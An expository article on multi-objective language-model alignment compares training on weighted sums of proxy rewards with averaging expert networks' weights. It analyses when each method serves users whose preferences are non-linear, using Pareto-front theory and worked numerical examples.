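# Weighted reward sums and weight interpolation when the true preference is non-linear

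## What are the two methods, and what makes a preference non-linear?

Multi-objective alignment is the training of a language model toward several goals, such as helpfulness, safety and factual accuracy. Developers seldom have a direct measure of what users want, so they train on a proxy score for each goal and must decide how to combine the scores. One common method trains a model on a weighted sum of the scores, with fixed weights. Another trains a separate model on each score and averages the models' parameters. Both methods are clearly justified when the user's own preference is a weighted sum of the same scores, but many preferences are not. For example, someone who needs every answer to be both helpful and safe cannot express that preference as a weighted sum of helpfulness and safety.

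### Rewards, policies and the reference model

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible answer. Researchers call this mapping from prompts to probabilities a policy. Reward training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The scores usually come from a reward model, a second network fitted to human judgements. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure. Annotators see a prompt with two answers and mark the better one on some property, such as helpfulness. The reward model learns a score r(x, y) for each prompt x and answer y, so that the difference between two answers' scores predicts how often people prefer one to the other. The standard choice is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer y₁ to y₂ is σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ is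 the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability.

Such a score is a proxy reward. Training optimises it in place of the true objective, which is what the user wants. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) point out in *Rewarded soups* that the true objective is often unspecified at training time, and that a mismatch between it and the proxy can lead to poor results.

Pursuit of the score alone could erase what the model learned earlier, or drive it toward answers that the reward model overrates. Developers therefore keep the model as it stood before reward training, the reference model, and charge the new policy for moving away from it. The quantity that training maximises is

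average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the policy and π_ref the reference model. The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the logarithm of π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x). It is zero when the two assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the policy favours answers that were unlikely before. The number β sets the strength of this KL penalty.

### Training on a weighted sum

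Weighted-sum training combines N proxy rewards r₁, …, r_N using non-negative weights μ₁, …, μ_N that sum to one. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) writes the objective as the average of μ₁r₁ + … + μ_N r_N, minus a penalty for deviating from the reference model. Because averaging is linear, this equals the weighted sum of the N average rewards, minus the same penalty. The method is also called linear scalarisation, MORL or MORLHF.

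Rame and colleagues describe a procedure for a user whose preference is still unknown. The developer picks M settings of μ and does a full training run for each, producing M models. Once the user's true objective is known, the developer scores all M models on validation prompts and deploys the best.

The drawback of this approach is the number of training runs. A small change in preference can require a very different model, so the settings have to be close together. With steps of 0.1, there are 11 settings for two rewards, 66 for three, and 286 for four. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (October 2026) still gives the same reason for looking beyond this approach, since N preferences require N training runs and N copies of the model.

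### Averaging networks instead of rewards

Rame and colleagues proposed weight interpolation as the cheaper route, and named its product a rewarded soup. The developer trains one model per proxy reward, all from the same starting point. Each of these experts has its own network weights θᵢ, the billions of numbers that determine what the network computes. The developer then chooses mixing coefficients λ₁, …, λ_N, again non-negative and summing to one, and forms a new network by averaging the experts number by number:

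θ = λ₁θ₁ + … + λ_N θ_N

Trying another λ requires no training, only scoring some answers. So the developer tries many values of λ, tests each on validation prompts against the user's objective, and keeps the best. The result is a single network that takes no more compute to run than one expert. One of the 2023 experiments started from LLaMA-7b, a language model with seven billion parameters, and trained it to summarise news. One proxy scored completeness and the other factuality. Two training runs gave a continuous range of models between the two experts.

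The reward weights μ are fixed before training starts and multiply scores, while the mixing coefficients λ multiply network weights after training has ended. If each μ is one half, the model trains throughout on the mean of both scores. If each λ is one half, the result is the midpoint between two networks, each trained on only one of the rewards. A network's output is not a linear function of its weights, so this midpoint is not guaranteed to behave like a sensible compromise. Rame and colleagues adopt the working hypothesis that it does, and test it.

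Both methods use the user's objective only to choose among finished models, so the objective can take any form that ranks them. The restriction to weighted sums comes earlier, in how each method produces those models. A user with a non-linear preference can always pick the best model produced, but that model may not be good.

### The Pareto front

Suppose four models have the following average scores for helpfulness and safety: A has 9 and 2, B has 7 and 6, C has 6 and 5, and D has 3 and 9. Model B beats C on both scores, so nobody who wants more of each would choose C. Switching between any two of A, B and D raises one score and lowers the other. These three form the Pareto front, the set of outcomes in which no proxy reward can rise without another falling. A user with a reward weight of 0.8 on helpfulness prefers A, one with equal weights prefers B, and one with a weight of 0.8 on safety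 prefers D.

*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) defines the front as the set of undominated policies when the user's utility may be any function that increases with every average score. This definition covers linear preferences and many, but not all, non-linear ones, as the cases below show.

### Three ways of not being a weighted sum

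**A utility of averages.** The user averages each proxy over all answers, then combines the averages by a rule other than a weighted sum. An operator might judge a customer-service model by the lower of its average helpfulness and its average safety. By that rule, A is worth 2, B is worth 6 and D is worth 3. This method suits someone who cares about long-run performance. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, give the example of a company that processes large numbers of videos every day and cares about average power use, throughput and delay. Researchers in multi-objective learning call this criterion scalarised expected returns.

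With a **per-answer utility**, known technically as expected scalarised returns, the user judges each answer separately and those judgements are then averaged. For example, the user may require each answer to be both helpful and safe. Hayes and colleagues use a commuter to illustrate the difference between judging the average and judging each outcome. Only the average journey time matters if the employer is flexible, because early days make up for late ones, but a commuter who is fined for every late arrival needs to be on time every day.

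The two criteria can rank the same models in opposite order. Suppose one model answers half of all prompts fully but dangerously, scoring 10 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, and refuses the other half, scoring 0 and 10. It averages 5 on both. A second model scores 4 on both for every answer. The first model wins 5 to 4 if we compare the lower of each model's two averages, but loses 0 to 4 if we take the lower score for each answer and then average. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) gives a similar example in which the utility is the product of two objectives. One policy has the higher average on both objectives, but its product is zero in every run, so a user who depends on a single run should choose the other policy.

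In both examples, the model that loses under the per-answer criterion dominates the winner on average scores. A search limited to the Pareto front of averages would therefore discard the model that a user with this criterion wants.

A utility of averages is u(E[r]) and a per-answer utility is E[u(r)], where r is the list of proxy scores, u is the user's utility function and E is the average over answers. If u is a weighted sum, the two are equal because a linear utility commutes with the expectation (*AETDICE*, 2026). If u is concave (it favours balance or has diminishing returns), the per-answer utility cannot exceed the utility of averages. Any gap between them comes from variation between answers.

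Wang and colleagues work through a numerical case of "helpful and harmless". They count an answer as good on a property if people would prefer it to a chosen reference answer, which for harmlessness is a stock refusal. One answer beats the references with probability 0.9 on both properties. Another does so with probability 0.45 on helpfulness and 0.99 on harmlessness. Converted to Bradley–Terry scores, the two answers have the same total, so training on the raw sum does not favour the balanced one. Yet if the two judgements are independent for a given answer, the balanced answer has a 0.81 probability of being good on both properties, and the other has about 0.45. Training on the logarithm of that joint probability, with a penalty strength of one, raises the ratio of the balanced answer's probability to the other's to about 1.8 times its value in the reference model.

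Diminishing returns cause a similar problem even with only one reward. A reader would notice little difference between an answer that beats the reference 99% of the time and one that beats it 99.9% of the time. Training on the raw score multiplies the probability of the second answer relative to the first by ten, while training on the transformed score multiplies it by 1.01.

**The user may care about a quality that no proxy measures.** Suppose the developer has trained for completeness and factuality, and the user wants summaries that a ten-year-old can follow. Two summaries can have identical scores on both proxies but differ in how hard they are to read, so no function of the two scores, linear or otherwise, can express what the user wants. Training on the proxies helps only to the extent that they correlate with readability. Rame and colleagues tested a similar case by judging image captions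 with metrics they had not trained on.

### From the weighted sum to the worst score

A single formula connects the weighted sum with the lowest score. Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, take it from social choice theory, where it serves to combine the welfare of several people:

(α₁r₁^p + … + α_N r_N^p)^(1/p), with p ≤ 1

The αᵢ are importance weights that sum to one, and the scores must be positive. At p = 1 the formula is the ordinary weighted sum. As p falls, low scores count for more. With equal weights, scores of 9 and 1 give 5 at p = 1, 4 at p = ½, 3 as p approaches zero (the geometric mean) and 1.8 at p = −1. At p = −∞ they give 1, the lower score, and the importance weights no longer matter. Scores of 5 and 5 give 5 at every p.

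The formula can be a per-answer utility or a utility of averages, depending on its inputs. Xiong and Singh introduce it with the scores of a single answer, but the inputs in their algorithm's objective are average rewards, with the KL penalty subtracted from each.

Non-linear rules, unlike weighted sums, also need a meaningful zero. Human comparisons fix only the differences between scores on the same prompt, so a reward model may add any constant to all of them. The constant doesn't affect which answer wins under a weighted sum, but it can when the rule takes the lower of two scores. If one answer scores 9 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, and another scores 5 for both, the second wins because its lower score is 5 rather than 1. Adding 10 to every safety score changes the pairs to 9 and 11 against 5 and 15, and the first answer wins. The claim that a user cares about "the worse of helpfulness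 and safety" therefore has no definite meaning until someone specifies which level of helpfulness corresponds to which level of safety. Wang and colleagues deal with this by measuring each score relative to the reference answer's score, and Xiong and Singh by fixing the average score of a known baseline policy.

### Preferences without compensation

In a weighted sum, a large enough gain in one reward can offset any loss in another. With equal weights, gaining a point of helpfulness makes up for losing a point of safety, however low safety already is. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) object in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* that a high score on one dimension can therefore mask a critical violation on another.

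A preference is non-compensatory when no amount of one good makes up for a lack of another. Under the lower-score rule, for example, raising helpfulness from 5 to 500 adds nothing if the other score stays at 5. A required minimum on each objective is also non-compensatory, and *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (2021) gives it as an example of non-linear utility. The strictest form is the lexicographic preference, which ranks options by the most important attribute and uses the next only to break ties. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences*, the economist Gérard Debreu showed that no standard utility function can represent such a preference, so the p-norm formula can't either.

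Strict priority also has a drawback. Goswami, Mitra and Sen (2021), in *A characterization of lexicographic preferences*, observe that it is unreasonable mainly when a trivial advantage on the first attribute outweighs an enormous one on the second. They see merit in the rule where differences on the first attribute are never trivial. A weighted sum can imitate the rule in just those cases. If safety is a yes-or-no label on a single answer and helpfulness has an upper limit, a large enough reward weight on safety ranks every safe answer above every unsafe one. But averages over thousands of answers can differ by very small amounts, so under any fixed weights, an achievable gain in average helpfulness can outweigh a sufficiently small drop in average safety.

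### What the 2023 proof leaves open

Weighted sums are still the usual choice. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, describe reducing several objectives to one score as common practice and list fixed linear weights among the standard ways to do it. Xiong and Singh found only one earlier work that used the p-norm formula with p below one to align language models to several objectives.

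Rame and colleagues prove that if rewarded soups trace out the Pareto front, then for each user whose true objective is a weighted sum of the proxy rewards, some λ is optimal. They list the restriction to linear objectives as a limitation and concede that linear utilities cannot capture every human preference. In their experiments, interpolation still improved results for other objectives. To handle such objectives better, they suggest continuing to add new and diverse proxy rewards, so that weighted sums of them come closer to whatever a user might want.

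## When can a weighted sum reach the best policy for a non-linear preference?

If a utility of averages rises with every average score, and the model can adopt any distribution over answers, the user's best policy also maximises some weighted sum of the proxy rewards. The difficult part is finding those weights and then getting training to settle on the right policy. For a per-answer utility, suitable weights are not guaranteed to exist, and training on a weighted sum can move the model away from what the user wants, sometimes no matter which weights are used.

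### Why the achievable averages form a convex set

The average score of a policy π on proxy reward i is

R_i(π) = Σ_x p(x) Σ_y π(y|x) r_i(x, y)

where p(x) is the probability of prompt x. The policy's probabilities enter this formula only as multipliers of fixed scores, so the average is linear in them. Now take two policies, π and π′, and toss a coin before each answer to decide which of them replies. If π replies with probability α, the average score on every proxy is αR_i(π) + (1 − α)R_i(π′). On a plot with one axis per proxy reward, the coin toss can reach every point on the straight line between the two policies. A set is convex when it contains the whole line between any two of its points, so the set of achievable averages is convex.

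Unlike weight interpolation, the coin toss keeps the two networks separate and uses one of them for each answer, so its averages lie exactly on the line. A single network could in principle reproduce the coin toss, because next-token probabilities can describe any distribution over complete answers.

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. Answer A scores 1 on the first proxy and 0 on the second, B scores 0 and 1, and C scores 0.4 on both. No single answer dominates another, but a model that gives A half the time and B half the time averages 0.5 on both proxies, which beats a model that always gives C. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* has a similar example with rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). There an agent can beat the third action on both objectives without randomizing, by alternating between the first two, provided it does not discount later rewards too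 heavily.

The proof is longer for tasks with several steps, because a robot's early choices affect which situations it meets later, so the average reward is no longer linear in its action probabilities. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the achievable average rewards still form a convex set if the policy may choose at random among actions, even when it looks only at the current situation. Researchers had believed for more than a decade that this set was irregular. One of their two proofs uses how often a policy takes each action in each situation, with later steps given less weight. The average rewards are linear in these frequencies, and the possible frequencies form a convex set.

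This complication usually doesn't arise in language-model training. Lu and Jiang, for instance, treat each prompt as a situation and the complete answer as a single action, so the simple coin-toss argument is enough.

### From a front point to its weights

Let v be the average scores of a policy on the Pareto front. No achievable point beats v on every score, so the achievable set doesn't overlap the region of points that do. Both sets are convex. By the separating hyperplane theorem, a flat boundary (a line for two rewards, a plane for three) runs between them and through v. The direction perpendicular to this boundary, pointing toward the better points, gives the weights. None is negative, because the region of better points extends without limit toward higher scores. Every achievable point lies on the boundary or on the side away from the better points, so none has a higher weighted sum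 than v.

Lu, Herman and Yu state that any policy that maximises a weighted sum with all positive weights is on the front. They also state that every policy on the front maximises some weighted sum whose weights are non-negative and not all zero. Zero weights are allowed in the second case because some points at the ends of the front may need them. But with a zero weight, a policy that isn't on the front can tie for the maximum. For example, if all the weight is on helpfulness, two equally helpful models tie even if one is much safer.

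The result extends to users with non-linear preferences. If a user's utility rises with every average score, the best policy must be on the front, because any policy that dominated it would have higher utility. If the utility is the lower of two average scores, it does not always rise when one of them does, but at least one of the best policies is still on the front. In either case, some set of weights therefore makes that policy optimal for the weighted sum.

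For a smooth utility u, the weights are proportional to its slopes at the optimum. Suppose v is the best achievable point and w is any other. Because the set is convex, the user could move a small distance from v toward w. Such a move cannot raise the utility, so

∂u/∂v₁ · (w₁ − v₁) + … + ∂u/∂v_N · (w_N − v_N) ≤ 0

with the slopes taken at v. No achievable w therefore has a higher weighted sum than v when the slopes serve as weights.

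For example, a user's utility might be the logarithm of average helpfulness plus the logarithm of average safety. The slope of a logarithm is one divided by the score. If the best achievable averages are 8 for helpfulness and 2 for safety, the slopes are 1/8 and 1/2, which give reward weights of 0.2 and 0.8 when scaled to sum to 1. With a different model, for which the best averages are 5 and 5, the same user needs equal weights. The developer therefore cannot calculate the weights from the utility alone, because they also depend on what the model can do.

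If u is concave, the slope condition is enough to identify the best policy, which is any policy that maximises the weighted sum using u's slopes at that policy as weights. Otherwise, a policy can meet this condition and still be far from the best. The lower of two averages is concave, but it has a corner where the averages are equal and so no single slope there. When the optimum falls on that corner, the direction of the front determines the weights.

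The argument still holds with a KL penalty, because KL divergence is convex in the policy's probabilities. The policy that maximises u minus β times the KL divergence also maximises a weighted sum minus the same penalty, again with the slopes as weights. But the slopes need not add up to one, and in the logarithmic example they add up to 0.625. Dividing the whole objective by 0.625 makes the weights add up to one, but it also raises the penalty strength from β to 1.6β. A developer who tries many reward weights but keeps β fixed could therefore miss the user's best policy.

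### Finding the weights

In the three-answer example without a penalty, a user who cares about the lower of the two average rewards wants an even mix of A and B. This mix lies on a flat stretch of the front, so no weights make it the only optimum. Under equal weights, A and B both score 0.5, so every mix of the two is optimal, including the policy that always gives A and leaves the second average at zero. Under unequal weights, the even mix is not optimal. With weights of 0.51 and 0.49, for example, the only optimum is always giving A.

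Lu, Herman and Yu give two reasons why many weighted-sum algorithms perform poorly. The first is that when flat stretches join the corners of a front, almost every choice of weights leads to a corner. The few weights that make a flat stretch optimal are practically impossible to find, and a developer who did find them would get an arbitrary policy from that stretch. The second is that most reinforcement learning algorithms favour deterministic policies, while nearly all points on the front require random ones. They propose adding a strongly concave function of the action probabilities to every reward, which breaks the ties between policies on a flat stretch.

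The KL penalty has the same effect for language models. *SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) studies two objectives, each defined as an average reward minus the KL penalty. Under standard conditions, each choice of weights has exactly one optimal policy, and varying the weights across their full range reaches every point on the front of the penalised objectives. If a user cares only about the average rewards without the penalty, the existence argument still applies, because the policies within any fixed KL limit also achieve a convex set of averages.

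A unique optimum can still be hard to find. When training maximises an average score s with a KL penalty, the optimal policy has a known form:

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(s(x, y) / β)

Lu and Jiang use the equivalent formula for a single training step. In the three-answer example, suppose the reference model gives each answer one third of the time and β is 0.1. As the weight on the first proxy rises from 0.5 to 1 in steps of 0.1, its average score is 0.484, 0.830, 0.955, 0.987, 0.996 and 0.998. The first increase in weight accounts for two thirds of the total rise, and several of the later models are nearly identical. If a user's best policy averages about 0.65 on the first proxy, none of the eleven models trained at steps of 0.1 would be close to it.

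A smaller penalty makes the two averages even more sensitive to the weights. At β = 0.1, moving from equal weights to 0.51 and 0.49 changes the averages from 0.484 each to 0.527 and 0.442. At β = 0.01, the same change moves them from 0.5 each to 0.881 and 0.119.

Jiang, Huang and Chen address the uneven spacing. They measure how fast the averages move along the front as the weight changes, and choose weights that divide the front into equal lengths. These speeds aren't known in advance, so their method needs several training runs: it trains at some initial weights, estimates the distances between the resulting points, picks new weights and repeats. In tests that included language-model alignment, it covered the front more evenly than the methods they compared it with. Even coverage helps a user whose utility is unknown during training, because some model is then likely to be near the best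 one for that user.

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, also conclude that weighted sums can reach every policy on the Pareto front when randomness is allowed, but that the weights sometimes give poor control over which one results. They recommend a non-linear rule based on the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal score. The practical case against weighted sums is therefore stronger than the theoretical one, at least when the utility is applied to average rewards.

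### Do weighted sums "provably" miss part of the front?

Papers on language models often make a stronger claim. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, write that training with fixed weights "provably fails to capture non-convex Pareto fronts". This is correct as geometry. Maximizing a weighted sum can reach only the points where a flat boundary touches the achievable set from outside, and no such boundary can touch a point inside a dent. The claim matters for language models only if the set of average rewards they can achieve has dents.

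The paper cites *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* and Hayes and colleagues for support. Both describe the limitation but say that it disappears when policies may be random. According to the survey, the policies that are optimal for weighted sums are then enough for every user with an increasing utility of averages, because mixtures of them produce the rest of the front. The full front is necessary only when the utility may be non-linear, its exact form is unknown during training, and the policies must be deterministic.

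The survey's proof starts from the fact that mixtures of neighbouring weighted-sum optima form a continuous surface. If some policy lay above that surface, it would be optimal for some set of weights. But the surface includes a best policy for every set of weights, so no such policy can exist. Mixing policies that are not neighbours can give a worse result, because the line between them may pass below the surface.

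The survey's result requires the developer to build mixtures from several policies, but Lu, Herman and Yu (2023) show that a single stochastic policy can achieve the same averages. Later papers vary in how carefully they present this idea. *Learning Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Continuous Robot Control* (2024) repeats that weighted sums find only a subset of the front, then justifies using them with the 2023 result. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also cites the convexity of the achievable averages as the reason weighted sums can reach any point on the front. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) uses the safest wording, that weighted sums recover the full front when it is convex.

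A neural network's parameters determine its average scores through a highly non-linear and non-convex function, but the set of achievable averages can still be convex. For example, the probabilities of A, B and C are a non-linear function of a model's parameters, yet a model with enough freedom can reach every mixture of the three. In their second argument, Lu, Wang and colleagues conclude from the function's non-linearity and non-convexity that no fixed weights can find the best trade-offs, but those properties alone don't imply this.

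Practice can differ from the theory in two ways. A network might be unable to represent the mixture that fills a dent in the front, in which case the convexity proof no longer applies. Training might also stop at a poor solution before it reaches the optimum for its weights. Lu and Jiang, who both worked on the dynamic-weighting paper, later described the 2023 guarantees as valid in principle but dependent on strong assumptions about randomness and numerical stability. The objection is fair, but it shows only that the guarantee may fail for a particular network, not that weighted sums must miss part of the front. If a method that adjusts its weights during training gets better results, the cause could equally be a dent in the front or slower or less reliable training with fixed weights.

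### When the policy may not be random

If a model has to give one fixed answer to each prompt, weighted sums can miss undominated answers that lie in the dents. Among the three answers above, C is undominated, but no weighted sum selects it, because C scores 0.4 whatever the weights and either A or B always scores at least 0.5. Qiu and colleagues construct an example that proves the same point for deterministic policies in general.

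The dent shrinks as more prompts share the average. With two equally likely prompts of this kind, a deterministic model can average 0.5 on both proxies by giving A to one and B to the other, which beats always giving C. Over thousands of varied prompts, a deterministic model can come close to most mixtures by varying its behaviour between prompts. The limitation is most serious when one prompt, or one very common kind of prompt, accounts for much of the total.

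Developers should also check how the deployed model chooses its answers. The policy trained at β = 0.1 with equal weights gives A and B with probability 0.42 each, but this mixture helps only if the model samples its answers. If the model always returns its most likely answer, it returns only one of the two, and one of its averages falls to zero.

*GraphAllocBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has 19 test problems modelled on city management, some designed to have non-convex fronts. An agent distributes resources such as water, food and labour among competing demands, changing production by one unit at a time. The objectives are functions of the city's final production, and designers can build them from logarithms, bell curves, rounding functions and other parts to give the front a chosen shape. The baseline problem has a smooth, convex front, while others have fronts with dents or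 separate segments.

The evaluation runs each policy without randomness and scores the allocation it reaches. Without averaging across allocations, the front can remain non-convex, so a fixed weighted sum can miss allocations that no other allocation dominates. For the non-convex problems, the researchers use smooth Tchebycheff scalarisation, a non-linear rule. If the city could choose randomly between two allocations and cared only about the average result, the front would become convex. The benchmark is therefore good evidence about one-off decisions, but much weaker evidence about a chat model whose operator looks at averages over many prompts.

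Some users reject randomness on principle. Hayes and colleagues mention patients who would object to a random choice of medicine, and a reservoir where a good average could not justify a policy that might open the gates and flood the town below. In both cases, people care about what happens each time. Banning random policies would only partly address this concern, because a deterministic model can still treat one patient well and another badly.

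### When every answer counts separately

*Scalarisation-based risk concepts for robust multi-objective optimisation* (2024) points out that the choice between scalarised expected returns (a utility of averages) and expected scalarised returns (an average of per-answer utilities) also arises outside reinforcement learning. Anyone who combines several uncertain outcomes must decide whether to summarise each one before combining them or to combine them before summarising.

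Both criteria can apply to a language model at once. Its operator may see returns accumulate over a million answers, while a person who asks one medical question gets only one answer, like the patient who needs a treatment plan in *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024).

Theory for the per-answer criterion developed more slowly. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) defined coverage sets under both criteria. A coverage set is a set of policies that includes a best one for every possible utility. In 2021, Hayes and colleagues still described the coverage set for expected scalarised returns as an open problem and the criterion as understudied. *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* proposed a solution concept the same year. *Distributional Pareto-Optimal Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Cai,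 Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extended Pareto optimality from average returns to whole distributions of returns.

One reason for the delay is that standard algorithms plan a task by adding the immediate reward to the value of what follows. Hayes and colleagues warn that many of these algorithms stop working with a non-linear utility, because the value of a future reward then depends on what the agent has already collected. This problem doesn't arise when a reward model scores each complete answer once, because the developer can calculate u from the answer's proxy scores and use the result as a single reward.

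A per-answer utility is also linear in the policy's probabilities, because it fits the formula for R_i with u(r(x, y)) in place of r_i(x, y). The convexity argument doesn't help, because it concerns the average proxy scores, and the average per-answer utility is not a function of those averages. Two policies can have identical averages on every proxy and still differ widely in per-answer utility, just as they could differ in a quality that no proxy measures.

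With the KL penalty, training on a weighted sum gives the same policy as training on the per-answer utility exactly when, for each prompt, the utility of every answer the reference model can give equals a positive multiple of that answer's weighted sum plus a constant. The multiple must be the same for all prompts, and the developer has to adjust β to match it. The constant may vary between prompts because it does not affect the choice between answers. Most non-linear utilities do not satisfy this condition exactly.

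### The three answers worked through

In the constructed example, A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1), C = (0.4, 0.4), the reference model gives each answer one third of the time, and β = 0.1. Equal reward weights give A and B a score of 0.5 each and C a score of 0.4. Dividing these scores by β and exponentiating gives factors of e⁵ for A and B and e⁴ for C, which multiply the reference probabilities before they are rescaled to add up to one. Training on each answer's lower score instead gives A and B a score of 0 and C a score of 0.4.

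| Policy | Probability of A and of B, each | Probability of C | Lower of the two averages | Average of each answer's lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.467 | 0.133 |
| Trained on the equal-weight sum | 0.422 | 0.155 | 0.484 | 0.062 |
| Trained on each answer's lower score | 0.018 | 0.965 | 0.404 | 0.386 |

For a user who cares about the lower of the two average rewards, training on the weighted sum finds the best policy available at this penalty strength. The lower average can never exceed the mean of the two, and it equals the mean for the trained policy, whose two averages are the same. Any policy that did better on the lower average, after the penalty, would therefore also do better on the mean, which training has already maximised.

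The same training hurts a user who wants each answer to satisfy both goals. It lowers the probability of the only answer that scores above zero on both proxies, which cuts the average of each answer's lower score by more than half. Training on each answer's lower score nearly triples that average, but it reduces the lower of the two proxy averages from 0.467 to 0.404, so neither user would choose the other's model.

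Changing the weights does not help the second user. Moving away from equal weights raises the score of A or B and lowers the other's by the same amount, but because the policy depends exponentially on the score, the combined share of A and B grows. Equal weights therefore give C its largest possible share, which is 0.155 at this penalty strength. A stronger penalty keeps the model closer to the reference, but C's share stays below one third for every β. When C scores 0.4, weighted-sum training therefore can't do better for this user than leaving the reference model unchanged.

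The result reverses if C scores 0.6 on both proxies. Equal weights now rank C above A and B, and training with β = 0.1 raises C's probability to 0.576. The average lower score rises from 0.200 to about 0.346. Here the per-answer utility meets the exact condition, since each answer's lower score is six times the amount by which its weighted sum exceeds 0.5. Weighted-sum training with β divided by six would therefore produce exactly the same policy as per-answer training at the original β.

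At 0.4 the relation is still exact, but the multiple is minus four, so the weighted sum ranks the answers in the opposite order from the user. At 0.5 all three answers tie under the weighted sum, and training with equal weights leaves the reference model unchanged. In this example, the weighted sum therefore helps the second user only when the balanced answer scores above the midpoint of the two specialised ones.

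## What does weight interpolation guarantee, and where does the proof stop?

The guarantee for weight interpolation depends on two working hypotheses from Rame and colleagues, one about the networks that lie between the experts and one about the Pareto front. If the hypothesis about the front is true, then for every user whose utility rises with the average scores, some interpolated model is optimal, even when that utility isn't a weighted sum. The guarantee doesn't cover users who judge each answer separately or who care about a quality that no proxy measures. The hypotheses have been proved only for simplified reward functions, and researchers have since built a small network that violates the hypothesis about the front.

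### The two hypotheses

Let R_k(θ) be the average score on proxy k of a model with network weights θ. Linear mode connectivity holds if, for every proxy k and every choice of mixing coefficients,

R_k(λ₁θ₁ + … + λ_Nθ_N) ≥ λ₁R_k(θ₁) + … + λ_N R_k(θ_N)

The left side is the score of the averaged network (the soup), and the right side is the average of the experts' scores, using the same coefficients. If one expert averages 9 for helpfulness and 2 for safety, and the other averages 3 and 9, the midpoint of their weights must average at least 6 for helpfulness and 5.5 for safety. Earlier work defined connectivity for a single measure, such as accuracy, while Rame and colleagues require it for all N rewards at once.

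The coverage hypothesis is that for every point on the Pareto front, some soup has the same average scores. The front here consists of the best models the developer could obtain by fine-tuning from the same starting point with the same procedure. A better algorithm or more data might produce models beyond this front without contradicting the hypothesis.

Nobody knows the true front for a real model, so Rame and colleagues test coverage by comparing soups with models trained on weighted sums. This test is weaker than the hypothesis, because soups could match every weighted-sum model without covering the whole front. This could happen if the front formed by the networks the procedure can reach curves inward somewhere, since weighted-sum training misses that part too.

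Both hypotheses depend on a good pre-trained starting point, which keeps the experts' weights from drifting apart. According to Rame and colleagues, connectivity fails for networks trained from scratch. Even a shared starting point may not be enough. *LEMUR* (2026) trained two control policies for a simulated running robot from the same initial weights. Each policy learned from a different simulated teacher, but the teachers had similar preferences, with one weighting two rewards 0.6 and 0.4 and the other 0.4 and 0.6. Every interpolated policy still earned poor returns, including the midpoint. The paper's tentative explanation is that weight averaging works only while the trained networks stay in one linearly connected region.

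### Choosing an expert at random

The coin toss from the previous section extends to N experts. If an operator sends each prompt to expert i with probability λ_i, the average score on every proxy equals the right-hand side of the connectivity condition. This lottery requires no assumption about networks, but the operator must keep N models available.

Connectivity therefore means that one averaged network does at least as well as the lottery on every proxy, which can be a low standard. Suppose one expert averages 1 on the first proxy and 0 on the second, the other expert averages 0 and 1, and a third model would average 0.9 on both. A midpoint that averages 0.5 on both satisfies connectivity but is still far from the front.

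### The proof for weighted sums, and an extension

In their Lemma 1, Rame and colleagues assume coverage and consider a user whose true objective is a weighted sum of the proxy averages, with non-negative weights. They then argue as follows:

1. Take the attainable model that is best for this user.
2. If another model dominated it, that model would have a higher weighted sum, which contradicts the choice of the best model. The best model is therefore on the Pareto front.
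3. By coverage, some soup has the same average score on every proxy. Its weighted sum is the same, so the soup is also optimal.

Step 2 can fail when a weight is zero, because a dominated model can then tie for the best weighted sum. The proof still holds if step 1 picks a tied model that no other model dominates.

None of these steps depends on adding the scores together. As the previous section showed, the best model for any utility that rises with every average is also on the front, and so is at least one of the best models for the lower of two averages. If coverage holds, some soup has the same averages as such a model and therefore the same utility, so every user whose utility increases with the averages has an optimal soup. Rame and colleagues' restriction to linear rewards is therefore unnecessary once coverage holds, although they do not claim this extension themselves.

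Linearity does make the right soup easier to find. A user with known reward weights μ can try λ = μ first, which Rame and colleagues found to be close to optimal in an image-captioning test. A user with a non-linear utility has no such starting value and must search over λ on validation prompts. The utility may also have several peaks as λ varies, so a coarse search could miss the highest one.

Users with non-linear utilities can also be more sensitive to small gaps in coverage. Suppose that for every point on the front, some soup falls short by at most 0.1 on each average reward. A weighted-sum user loses at most 0.1 in utility, and so does a user who cares about the lower of the two averages. With a logarithmic utility, the loss depends on the starting level. A drop from 8 to 7.9 lowers utility by about 0.013, but a drop from 0.2 to 0.1 lowers it by 0.69. A user who requires average safety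 of at least 8 would reject a model that averages 7.9, however helpful it is.

### What connectivity gives without coverage

Connectivity alone supports a weaker guarantee for some non-linear users. Let R(θ) be the list of a model's proxy averages and θ_λ the soup with coefficients λ. If the utility u never falls when an average rises, and is also concave, then

u(R(θ_λ)) ≥ u(λ₁R(θ₁) + … + λ_N R(θ_N)) ≥ λ₁u(R(θ₁)) + … + λ_N u(R(θ_N))

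The first inequality follows from connectivity, which means the soup does at least as well as the lottery on every proxy. The second holds by the definition of concavity. The soup's utility is therefore at least the average of the experts' utilities under the same weights. This result also goes beyond what Rame and colleagues prove.

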